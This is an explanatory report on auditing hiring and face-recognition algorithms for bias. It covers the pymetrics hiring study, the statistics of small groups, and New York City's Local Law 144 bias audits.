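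The pattern held in the South African portraits, which Buolamwini and Gebru used to check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the errors. These portraits were sharp and consistently lit and showed people of many skin types, yet every error Microsoft's program made on them involved a darker-skinned woman. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour alone was responsible, since facial shape or styles of hair and dress could also matter if the training data lacked them. The results describe products on sale in the spring of 2017. The study used the same two gender labels as the software, so it could not measure how the programs treated people whom neither label fits.

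### Four million job applications

The warehouse and finance example is a simplified version of what researchers later found in real hiring records. The vendor pymetrics sells employers a screening tool based on short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each role, at least 50 of the employees who currently hold it play the games, and a model learns to distinguish them from other players in the vendor's database. The model then scores each applicant for that role and decides whether to recommend them. A typical position attracts thousands of applications, so an employer will probably reject the people the model doesn't recommend without reading their applications.

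*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the vendor's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor supplied the data under an agreement that did not let it veto the findings.

Over all positions together, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants is

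0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90

which passes. This agrees with an earlier analysis by the vendor's own researchers, who had reported averages over many positions and found nothing that would call for scrutiny under US law.

US guidelines, however, assess selection job by job. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate why with a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could have equal pooled rates for the two sexes. They therefore examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact against a group only if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the gap had to be too large to put down to chance. They measured the second condition with

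z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more is statistically significant at the 5% level. For the imaginary finance job, p is 0.40 and z is about 6.5, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck. With only 20 applicants in each group, the same selection rates would give a z of about 1.3, and the job would pass, a weakness that matters a great deal for small groups.

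Testing many positions creates the opposite problem. The records had enough information about race to test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. At the 5% level, luck alone would make about 39 of 772 gaps look significant even if every model treated everyone alike. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to deal with this. The tester works out a p-value for each of the *m* positions, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model treated both groups the same. The tester then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one in the ranking, at place *k*, that is no larger than

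(*k* / *m*) × 0.05

and counts that position and all those ranked before it as significant. The aim is to keep false findings to about one in twenty of the positions flagged.

After the correction, 82 of the 772 positions, or 10.62%, showed adverse impact against Black applicants. At most about four of these results are likely to be due to chance. Without the correction, the count would have been 136. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figure may matter too, since a regulator can investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of positions at once.

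The 82 positions were popular, receiving 25.87% of all applications from Black people, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected racial group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 47 positions showed adverse impact. These received 14.74% of all applications from Asian people, and the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

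### Where the failures disappeared

The study also gives an overall impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, lower than the 0.90 that comes from dividing the pooled rates. Bommasani and colleagues call the lower figure a "microaverage across positions", which seems to mean that they calculated a ratio within each position, against whichever group that position's model selected most often, and then averaged the ratios. The white applicants' ratio of 0.962 supports this reading, because they had the highest pooled rate and would score exactly 1 if the ratio came from pooled rates.

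Averaging within positions gets closer to the problem, but 0.839 still passes. Grouping positions by occupation mostly passes as well.

| How the results are combined | Impact ratio for Black applicants | Above 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| All applications pooled | 0.90 | Yes |
| Average of the ratios within positions | 0.839 | Yes |
| The same average, management jobs only | 0.873 | Yes |
| The same average, computing and mathematical jobs only | 0.809 | Yes |
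| The same average, architecture and engineering jobs only | 0.646 | No |
| Each position separately | Varies | 82 of 772 show adverse impact |

Management positions have a better average than positions as a whole, but 14.7% of them showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 10.62% overall.

Bana, one of the study's authors, explained the result in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, which she called "roughly the pattern we found". The published figures partly support this. Adding the missing 11,513 recommendations would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the rate for white applicants, so something elsewhere in the data must be offsetting the failures. Many positions may favour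 Black applicants slightly, or Black applicants may apply more often to positions with higher recommendation rates for everyone. A matching set of failures in the other direction probably isn't the cause, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

Combining groups hides failures in the same way as combining jobs. When applicants are grouped by sex alone, the tool seems to have almost no adverse impact on women, since positions with adverse impact against them received only 0.56% of their applications. Positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.84% of Black women's applications. Part of the difference comes from the method, because the highest rate among eight groups defined by race and sex tends to be higher than the highest rate between two groups. Even so, a vendor could publish accurate results for women that don't show Black women's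 chances.

### How far the race findings reach

Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they could not count affected people who left the question blank and could not test positions where fewer than 30 applicants answered it. That expectation is reasonable, but the ratio within any one position could be too high or too low if the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

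The records also end in 2022 and come from one vendor, whose game-based screening may work differently from résumé screening. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, so US law will not cover every position that failed the US test. The researchers divided scores into "recommend" and "do not recommend", as the vendor suggested, but some employers use finer grades. The researchers also could not see whom the employers hired.

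Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not by itself show that an employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell whether another procedure would have served the employers equally well with less disparity. A 2025 executive order has also left it unclear how federal agencies will treat this kind of unintentional discrimination. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers don't know why the tools are biased, so employers have no obvious way to fix the problem.

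Missing data and doubts about the law apply just as much to the pooled figure, which comes from the same applications as the 82 failing positions.

### What the external audit had checked

The vendor had already paid for and passed an external audit, which researchers at Northeastern University carried out in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, call this a "cooperative audit", in which outsiders examine a willing company's code and data. To protect the auditors' independence, the vendor paid the fee to the university as a grant before seeing any results, the contract was public, and the auditors kept their tests secret from the company. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the vendor, but they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

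According to *Algorithm Audits*, a web page by the audit team, the main question was whether the source code implemented the four-fifths rule as the company's documents described. The auditors read the code files for seven completed client projects and had the full data for one of them. They found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories, and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data an employer supplies about its staff.

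The software did not stop a data scientist from putting an untested model into use. The vendor relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which the data scientist had to complete and a colleague had to review. Wilson and colleagues thought this gave reasonable protection against carelessness and malice, and concluded that the vendor had passed, subject to stated limitations.

Those limitations explain how a sound audit could come before the later findings. Before an employer used a model, the code checked its fairness by running it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and sex, with equal numbers from each protected group. The model could be used if the ratio for this group was at least 0.8. But Black applicants for a particular finance job may play the games differently from the Black people in the reference group, and the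 white applicants may differ too. A model can therefore pass the check and still have adverse impact on the people it screens.

Wilson and colleagues recognised this risk and said they could not directly audit whether the reference group resembled real job seekers. They took some reassurance from the vendor's statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. But they did not audit that retesting, which should have caught the failing positions. The later study does not report whether the vendor found those positions itself or withdrew any of the models.

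The audit also left out intersectional groups. The company had expressed interest in them, but US regulators did not recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model to protect them might have exposed the company to legal challenge. The auditors also agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or assess whether the games predict performance at work.

The vendor's researchers, the external auditors and the later team could all be right. The researchers reported that outcomes were similar on average, the auditors established that the code performed its check before launch as described, and the later team found that outcomes in some positions were very different.

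Readers can easily think the audit established more than it did. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes it as an assessment of how well the company kept its commitment to fairness, with answers indicating accountability on every question. The paper quotes the auditors' qualification, but a commitment to fairness is much broader than a check on a reference group. The company's marketing also encouraged a broad reading. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests done on a new car before anyone drives it. Crash tests have a similar limitation, since they use standard dummies that don't represent every driver's body.

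### Rejected everywhere

Testing each position separately still misses a harm that builds up across employers. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection, which happens when a person applies to several positions and the software recommends them for none.

Imagine ten employers that each reject 40% of applicants, at exactly the same rate in every racial group. If their decisions are independent, the share of people who apply to all ten and fail everywhere is

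0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about one person in 10,000. If all ten use the same model with the same data, the share is 40%. Each employer's selection rates are identical in the two cases, and every impact ratio is 1. No single employer's audit can distinguish between them, however finely it divides the results. The evidence exists only in records that follow the same person from one employer to the next, which vendors may have but employers normally don't.

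The real records fall between these extremes. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so that 4% is about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one position.

The researchers compared these shares with what they would expect if each position's model rejected people at its actual rate but independently of the others. Systemic rejection was more common than expected for every number of applications they examined. This is unsurprising, because the tool stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any other position the person applies to within 330 days. Also, 42 models served positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies that shared a model would get the same score twice.

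It is harder to say how much of the excess comes from relying on one vendor. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judged them well and separately would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is limited because they had no measure of applicants' quality. They showed that the rejections are correlated, but not that the rejected applicants deserved better.

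A simulation provides some evidence that these people were not simply unemployable. The vendor ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, though a recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter. Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated people applying only to positions linked to their real choices through other applicants. On average, applicants had to apply to 25 positions before the chance of failing everywhere fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

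Regulators would have trouble noticing any of this. A person whom the software rejects everywhere may not belong to a group that discrimination law protects. The annual workforce reports that larger US employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission contain anonymous totals, so no one can use them to trace a person from one rejection to the next.

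## Why small groups escape statistical tests

Breaking results down by job and by group keeps averages from hiding failures, but each figure is then based on fewer people. Suppose a hiring tool advances half of all applicants but only 7 of the 20 from a small ethnic group. The group's selection rate is 35% and its impact ratio is 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule. Yet a tool that gave everyone the same 50% chance would still advance 7 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time.

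Statisticians call this accidental variation sampling error and express it with a confidence interval, a range around the measured rate. A sound method for calculating 95% intervals gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of samples. For 7 out of 20, or 35%, the interval runs from about 18% to 57%, so the tool could be severely biased against the group or slightly in its favour. For the same rate in a larger sample, 700 out of 2,000, the interval is only 33% to 37%.

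A significance test reduces the risk of mistaking chance for bias, but it can also miss a real gap. A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real gap of a certain size. If the power is low, an auditor who finds no significant gap has learned very little about whether one exists.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose the tool's true selection rate for the small group is 35%, and the reference group is so large that its 50% rate is practically certain. The number of group members an auditor needs is

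n = [ ( z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where p₀ is the reference rate and p₁ is the group's true rate. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level (1.96 for 5%) and the value of z₂ on the power (0.84 for 80%). This gives

n = [ (1.96 × 0.500 + 0.84 × 0.477) / 0.15 ]² ≈ 85

If the group makes up 0.5% of applicants, the employer needs about 17,000 applicants to have 85 from the group. Few employers get that many for one job. With 20 members, the auditor has about a one in four chance of detecting the gap.

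Groups must be even larger for a test to detect a disparity when most people get the unfavourable result. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the group sizes below which no disparity can be statistically significant. If a system rejects 90% of the whole population, even rejecting every member of a group counts as evidence of unfair treatment only if the group has at least 35 members.

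Some measures also use only part of the group. To measure how often a medical model misses a disease, an auditor can count only the patients who have it. If 10% of a group are ill, finding 85 useful cases requires 850 group members, or 170,000 patients overall when the group is 0.5% of the total. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on artificial patient data covering 16 diseases and 15 social characteristics. The size of a gap correlated only moderately with how often the audit found it significant (a rank correlation of 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest one the test could reliably detect raised the correlation to 0.78. A list of significant gaps therefore partly reflects which groups were large enough to test.

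### No failures in twenty tests

Testers may see no failures at all in a small group. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* explains for small medical trials:

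upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. This approximation, known as the rule of three, works well when *n* is large. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1%. After 20, the exact bound is about 14%, so a face recognition system could pass all 20 of its tests on a group and still fail for one member in eight.

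Drug safety specialists routinely use this rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators require the rule and that it also applies to subgroups defined by age or sex. Developers could easily add the same bound to any row of a model card that records no errors. But they would have to count people rather than files, because 300 photographs of five people are not 300 independent tests.

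### 140 groups and 10,000 cases

Intersectional groups get small very quickly. Two sexes, seven ethnic categories, five age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability give

2 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 140

combinations, or cells. A test set of 10,000 people has an average of 71 per cell, but real populations aren't evenly spread. If 2% of people belong to a certain ethnic category, 10% are in the oldest age band and 10% are disabled, and these characteristics are unrelated, the expected number of disabled women in that category and age band is one.

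*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of hospital records from 5,000 diabetes patients. The 2,689 women in it included 620 over 80, six of whom were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients. European auditors may face a harder task. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) counted 2,592 groups from six characteristics that included nationality and ethnic background but not age.

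Testing many cells also creates false alarms, as testing hundreds of job positions did. Even with a fair tool, about seven of the 140 cells would show a significant gap at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a gap in any one cell counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.036%. The table shows how this correction changes the auditor's chance of detecting the gap between 35% and 50%, calculated with the same approximate formula.

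| Members of the group | Applicants needed if the group is 0.5% of them | Chance of detection, one test | Chance of detection, corrected for 140 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,000 | 26% | Under 1% |
| 71 | 14,200 | 72% | 14% |
| 85 | 17,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 99% | 76% |

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, used in the study of four million job applications, is less strict than Bonferroni when many cells have real gaps. It helps much less when the tool harms only one group, because the smallest p-value then has to meet almost the same standard as under Bonferroni. An auditor can partly avoid this strictness by naming a few groups of particular concern in advance, but may again miss harm to groups nobody thought to name.

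### How a lack of evidence becomes a pass

Auditors often leave small groups out. New York City's rules for hiring audits let them exclude categories below 2% of the data, and the study of four million applications skipped positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Herlihy and colleagues observe that evaluators also merge small groups into a category such as "other", whose members may have little in common. These rules are sensible because a rate based on three people is nearly meaningless and may identify them. But a reader who sees no failing groups in the final table may not realise that it omits the smallest groups.

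US hiring guidelines contain a similar exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an impact ratio below 0.8 might not count as adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. This protects employers from accusations based on chance differences, but a tool can also treat a small group badly for years without any one audit producing enough evidence to show it.

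A small sample can also become an excuse for not doing the calculation. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development summarises a 1981 ruling about an employer with 253 hourly workers, of whom 23 (9%) were Black. The employer discharged 14 workers in one year, eight of them Black, and the ruling held that this number was too small to support a statistically significant conclusion. If the employer had picked the 14 at random from that workforce, the chance of eight or more being Black would have been about three in a million. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for the disparity, though the figure doesn't prove discrimination, because several dismissals might have had a common cause.

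Roy and colleagues point out that an audit reporting "no significant difference" may mean that there is no disparity, that the auditors examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small. The reported result looks the same in all three cases. An audit can also miss a disparity because of the test it uses. In simulations described in *FairTree* (2026), one common type of test had almost no power to detect moderate gaps that another test could often find. SliceLine, a tool for finding groups on which a model performs badly, detected nothing in any of 24 conditions at its default setting.

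Anterior sells software that helps US health insurers decide in advance whether to cover a treatment. The company audited this software in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026), comparing its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. The medical notes contained usable information on race for only 920 patients, whom the researchers divided into white and non-white.

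The error rates were 7.3% for white patients and 6.7% for non-white patients. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.8 to +3.7 percentage points, just inside the company's tolerance of 5 points either way. An auditor whose checklist covered only significance and tolerance would have recorded a pass. But the researchers also calculated the test's power, which was 51%, well below the 80% they required. When they adjusted for the medical guideline and one other characteristic, the interval extended slightly beyond the tolerance. They rightly called the evidence on race inconclusive. Even a clear pass would have been little evidence about any particular non-white group, and a 5-point tolerance is generous when the error rate is about 7%.

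Presuming a system is fair until proven otherwise also gives companies an incentive to avoid collecting data, or, as Himmelreich and colleagues put it, to "look the other way". In the hiring example, an employer with records of 85 group members has an 80% chance of getting caught, but one with records of 20 has only about a 26% chance. They also criticise a measure that multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model can pass even if it is wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population.

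When Himmelreich and colleagues simulated data collection on public datasets, the incentive to avoid collecting more data mostly disappeared, because training on the extra data improved the model. This is encouraging for developers who retrain their models, but it doesn't help with a finished tool, where more data can only reveal faults.

Newer measures can have the same weakness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) scores each group by the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval for its disparity, or as zero if the interval includes zero. This makes sense as a guide for training, since correcting gaps that are due to chance makes the model less accurate for no benefit. It could mislead as an audit score, because having less data widens the interval, which can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

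### Getting more evidence about small groups

The most direct remedy is oversampling, which means testing more members of a small group than its share of the population would provide. *Gender Shades* did this by choosing parliaments with many women and many darker-skinned members. Oversampling works well when testers can recruit people or collect photographs. But an auditor of past hiring decisions can't create more applicants, and volunteers may differ from real applicants, which was also a weakness of the hiring vendor's reference group.

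Organisations that use the same system could also pool their records. If 17 employers each have 1,000 applicants, including five from the small group, together they have the 85 they need. This assumes that the tool works similarly for all of them. Adding up the applications can hide failures or make them appear where there are none, as it did with the warehouse and finance jobs. It is better to calculate the gap within each employer and average the gaps, so that different mixes of jobs don't create a false gap. Gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out, and five applicants per employer are too few to show whether that has happened.

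Statistical models can borrow strength, meaning that they use results from related groups to improve the estimate for a small one. Herlihy and colleagues first calculate the ordinary result for each group. They then fit a regression of the form

μₐ = θ₀ + θ · φₐ

where μₐ is the system's true performance for group *a*, φₐ is a list of the group's features, and θ₀ and θ are numbers that the regression estimates. The features include each characteristic separately and all their combinations. A penalty keeps the estimated effects small unless the data clearly support larger ones. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on the other 614 women over 80 and on Hispanic patients of other ages. For a large group, the model can reproduce the ordinary result.

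In tests on hospital and speech recognition data, this method was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for small groups. But it works best when an intersectional group resembles the groups it overlaps with, and the harms that most concern auditors may occur in groups that don't. For the Face++ program in *Gender Shades*, adding the separate effects of sex and skin type to the error rate for lighter-skinned men predicts an error rate of 5.9% for darker-skinned women, but their actual rate was 34.5%. The regression could detect the added effect of the combination if the data included hundreds of darker-skinned women, but if there were only six, the penalty would tend to pull the estimate towards 5.9%.

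Artificial test cases have a similar limitation. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) describes software that generates extra test data for sparse groups. When the researchers required at least 100 real people for each intersection, the real test set gave no estimate for many intersections, and the generated data gave more accurate estimates overall. But a generator trained on few members of a group has to extrapolate what the others are like, largely from people outside the group. Testers can also write cases by hand, such as a person pushing a wheelchair backwards. One such case can prove that a system can fail in a particular way, but it can't show how often that happens.

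### Intervals and a third verdict

When more data isn't available, an auditor can at least report the uncertainty. The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable for small groups. For example, it gives a width of zero when a group has no failures. Ferrara and colleagues therefore switch to a Bayesian method when any of the relevant counts is below 30. They start by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, update that assumption with the observed counts, and draw many random values from the resulting distribution to find a range for the disparity. The resulting interval is more trustworthy, but still wide for a tiny group.

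Auditors can also use an interval for equivalence testing, which drug regulators have long used to compare medicines. The company has to show that any disparity is smaller than a tolerance fixed in advance, whereas in ordinary testing the auditor has to prove that a disparity exists. Huang and Hooker (2026) propose three verdicts in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. A system passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass and should lead to more data collection or some other step agreed beforehand.

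This removes the advantage of having little data, but even a fair tool needs a large group to pass. Suppose the tool selects 50% of the small group, and the employer must show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 40%, which corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.8. For an 80% chance of success, the employer needs about 150 group members, compared with 85 to detect the biased tool in the earlier example. With 71 members, the average for the 140 cells, a perfectly fair tool would get an inconclusive result nearly half the time. A regulator that banned every tool with an unresolved cell would ban almost all of them, including the fair ones. A more reasonable rule would make the consequences depend on the stakes, for instance by requiring human review for people in unresolved groups when a mistake could deprive them of medical care.

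Reporting confidence intervals may not be enough to change how people read an audit. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misunderstandings of significance tests and intervals were widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training. A manager who sees "18% to 57%" may look only at the middle of the range. Plain wording beside the numbers, such as "too few people to tell", would probably make the result harder to mistake for a pass.

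## New York City's hiring audits: a legal requirement step by step

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Under the city's Local Law 144 of 2021, employers may not use software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

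To write those rules, the department had to decide how auditors should treat pooled results, very small groups and missing data. Its choices determine how much a reader can learn from an audit that follows every step.

### Who decides that the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, a phrase the department defined in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets this definition if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgement. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion.

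The employer makes this judgement itself, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge it. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical software and have different obligations, depending on how they describe their hiring process. An applicant may find a published audit at one company but not at the other.

The audits also leave out people who haven't applied yet. In its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department explains that the law doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. If such software never invites disabled people to apply, for example, no audit under this law will include them.

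Employers are responsible for having the audit done, though a vendor may arrange one for its customers. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Auditors don't need a licence or the department's approval.

### Which data the auditor may use

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool has assessed real candidates. These records may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own records or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum contribution. Under the department's guidance, the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position, so auditors may combine records from warehouse and finance jobs, even though a pooled figure can hide adverse impact in one of them.

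If there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data instead. The phrase is confusing because significance is a property of a result, and an audit of a perfectly fair tool should usually find no significant gaps however much data it uses. The department presumably meant that the auditor needs enough data to detect a gap, but it left the auditor to decide how much. It also set no standards for test data, saying that it wanted to allow flexibility while good practice developed. The auditor only has to explain where the test data came from and why it didn't use historical data.

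Employers that don't record applicants' race or sex may also end up using test data. The guidance forbids them to infer these characteristics, for instance from names. This keeps applicants from being categorized by guesswork, but it also means that employers may qualify for the least demanding kind of audit because they lack this data.

### Which groups the auditor counts

The rule uses the two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups listed in a standard federal report on employers' workforces. Auditors calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each of the 14 combinations, which makes 23 ratios in all. Including the combinations improves on many voluntary audits, including the one that pymetrics passed in 2020. If a covered tool treated Black women as Emma DeGraffenreid said General Motors did, the auditor would normally have to report a ratio of zero for them.

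The required categories don't include age, disability or pregnancy. Industry lobbying helped shape both these omissions and the definition of a covered tool, according to a study of public comments on the draft rules (Groves and colleagues, 2024, cited in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Auditors can do more, since the law says a bias audit "shall include but not be limited to" the required tests. But nearly every audit reviewed in *Auditing the Audits* kept strictly to the required categories.

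Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could mean a group of 199 people among 10,000 applicants. Under the department's rule, the summary must still give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, along with the auditor's reason for excluding it. A reader can therefore work out the ratio, but someone who only scans the column of ratios will miss the group.

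A percentage cutoff is a poor way to decide which ratios are reliable, since 199 people are easily enough to detect a gap between selection rates of 35% and 50%. In a pooled audit of a million applications, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 19,999 people.

In small audits, the same threshold allows ratios based on so few people that they are almost meaningless. One of the rule's worked examples has 168 applicants, four of whom are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor can't exclude them. Three of the four score above the median, which gives the group a ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

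In the other worked example, which has 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 who applied. The auditor in the example reports this ratio but could have left it out, and all the remaining ratios would then have been above 0.8. The ratio is weak evidence of bias, since one more selection would have raised it to 0.90, but an auditor could explain that and still report it.

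### What the employer publishes

The employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date the employer first used the tool, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. For each category, it also gives the number of applicants, the rate and, unless the auditor excluded the category from that calculation, the impact ratio. The employer can keep the full audit private.

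If the tool gives applicants a score, the auditor calculates a scoring rate instead of a selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants in the audit. But Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. The employer, however, interviews only the top 10%, who consist of 150 people from the first group and 50 from the second. The ratio at the actual cut-off is

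(50 / 1,000) / (150 / 1,000) = 0.33

and the employer never has to calculate it.

The law sets no pass mark. In the rule's example with 168 applicants, ten of the 14 ratios for combinations of race and sex are below 0.8, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The imaginary employer has still met the audit requirement. According to the department's guidance, the law requires no specific action whatever the results are.

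Employers must still obey the laws against discrimination, which other agencies enforce. The city's Commission on Human Rights handles complaints under city law, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles those under federal law. The city's audits therefore depend on protections that may be weakening. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the federal commission, accuses the Trump administration of attacking the rules against unintentional discrimination.

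Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that they use such a tool. A general notice on a website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if there is one, but the rule doesn't require employers to offer one.

### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites and copying figures from documents in many formats. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. The reports came from 31 organisations and involved 22 vendors and 11 auditors. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

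In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together. Of the individual breakdowns, 23% had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, the tool selected members of a non-white group, or gave them high scores, at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

An earlier result sounds much more reassuring. According to Gerchick and colleagues, Wright and colleagues examined 386 impact ratios from 13 reports and found that 96% exceeded 0.8. The two results come from different samples but are compatible. If each of the 23 ratios in an audit had a 4% chance of being low, independently of the others, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A vendor can therefore advertise that nearly all its ratios are above 0.8 even when most audits contain a low one.

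Neither percentage measures how many of the tools are biased. Ratios for small groups often fall below 0.8 by chance, and pooling data or using the median can hide real gaps.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. In some audits with test data, the auditor had generated fake applicants' scores with a random number function. If the function draws scores the same way for every group, the impact ratios will approach 1 as the number of fake applicants grows, whatever the tool does to real people. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

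When an audit used historical data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that published the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found what they call silent duplicates, identical results that appear more than once without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all published audits of tools sold by the vendor HireVue, and these audits probably included results from the same underlying analyses. The law allows this kind of sharing, but an applicant to JetBlue would learn little about JetBlue from such an audit.

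### When race or sex is unknown

Applicants can usually decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits reported that this information was missing for some applicants. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. They are included in the published number of unknowns but not in any group's selection rate.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. Suppose a group has *k* known members, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie somewhere in the range

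s / (k + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (k + x)

The lower end is the selection rate if the tool rejected every unknown applicant, and the upper end is the rate if it selected all of them. Dividing both by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

For example, suppose the tool selected 20 of a group's 40 known members, 60 applicants are unknown, and the reference group's rate is 50%. The published ratio is 1.0. The group's true selection rate could be as low as 20/100 or as high as 80/100, so the bounds on its ratio are

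0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4 and 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6

Under this assumption, the true values of 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers don't think it likely that all the missing people belong to one group, but they chose the assumption because it is the least restrictive.

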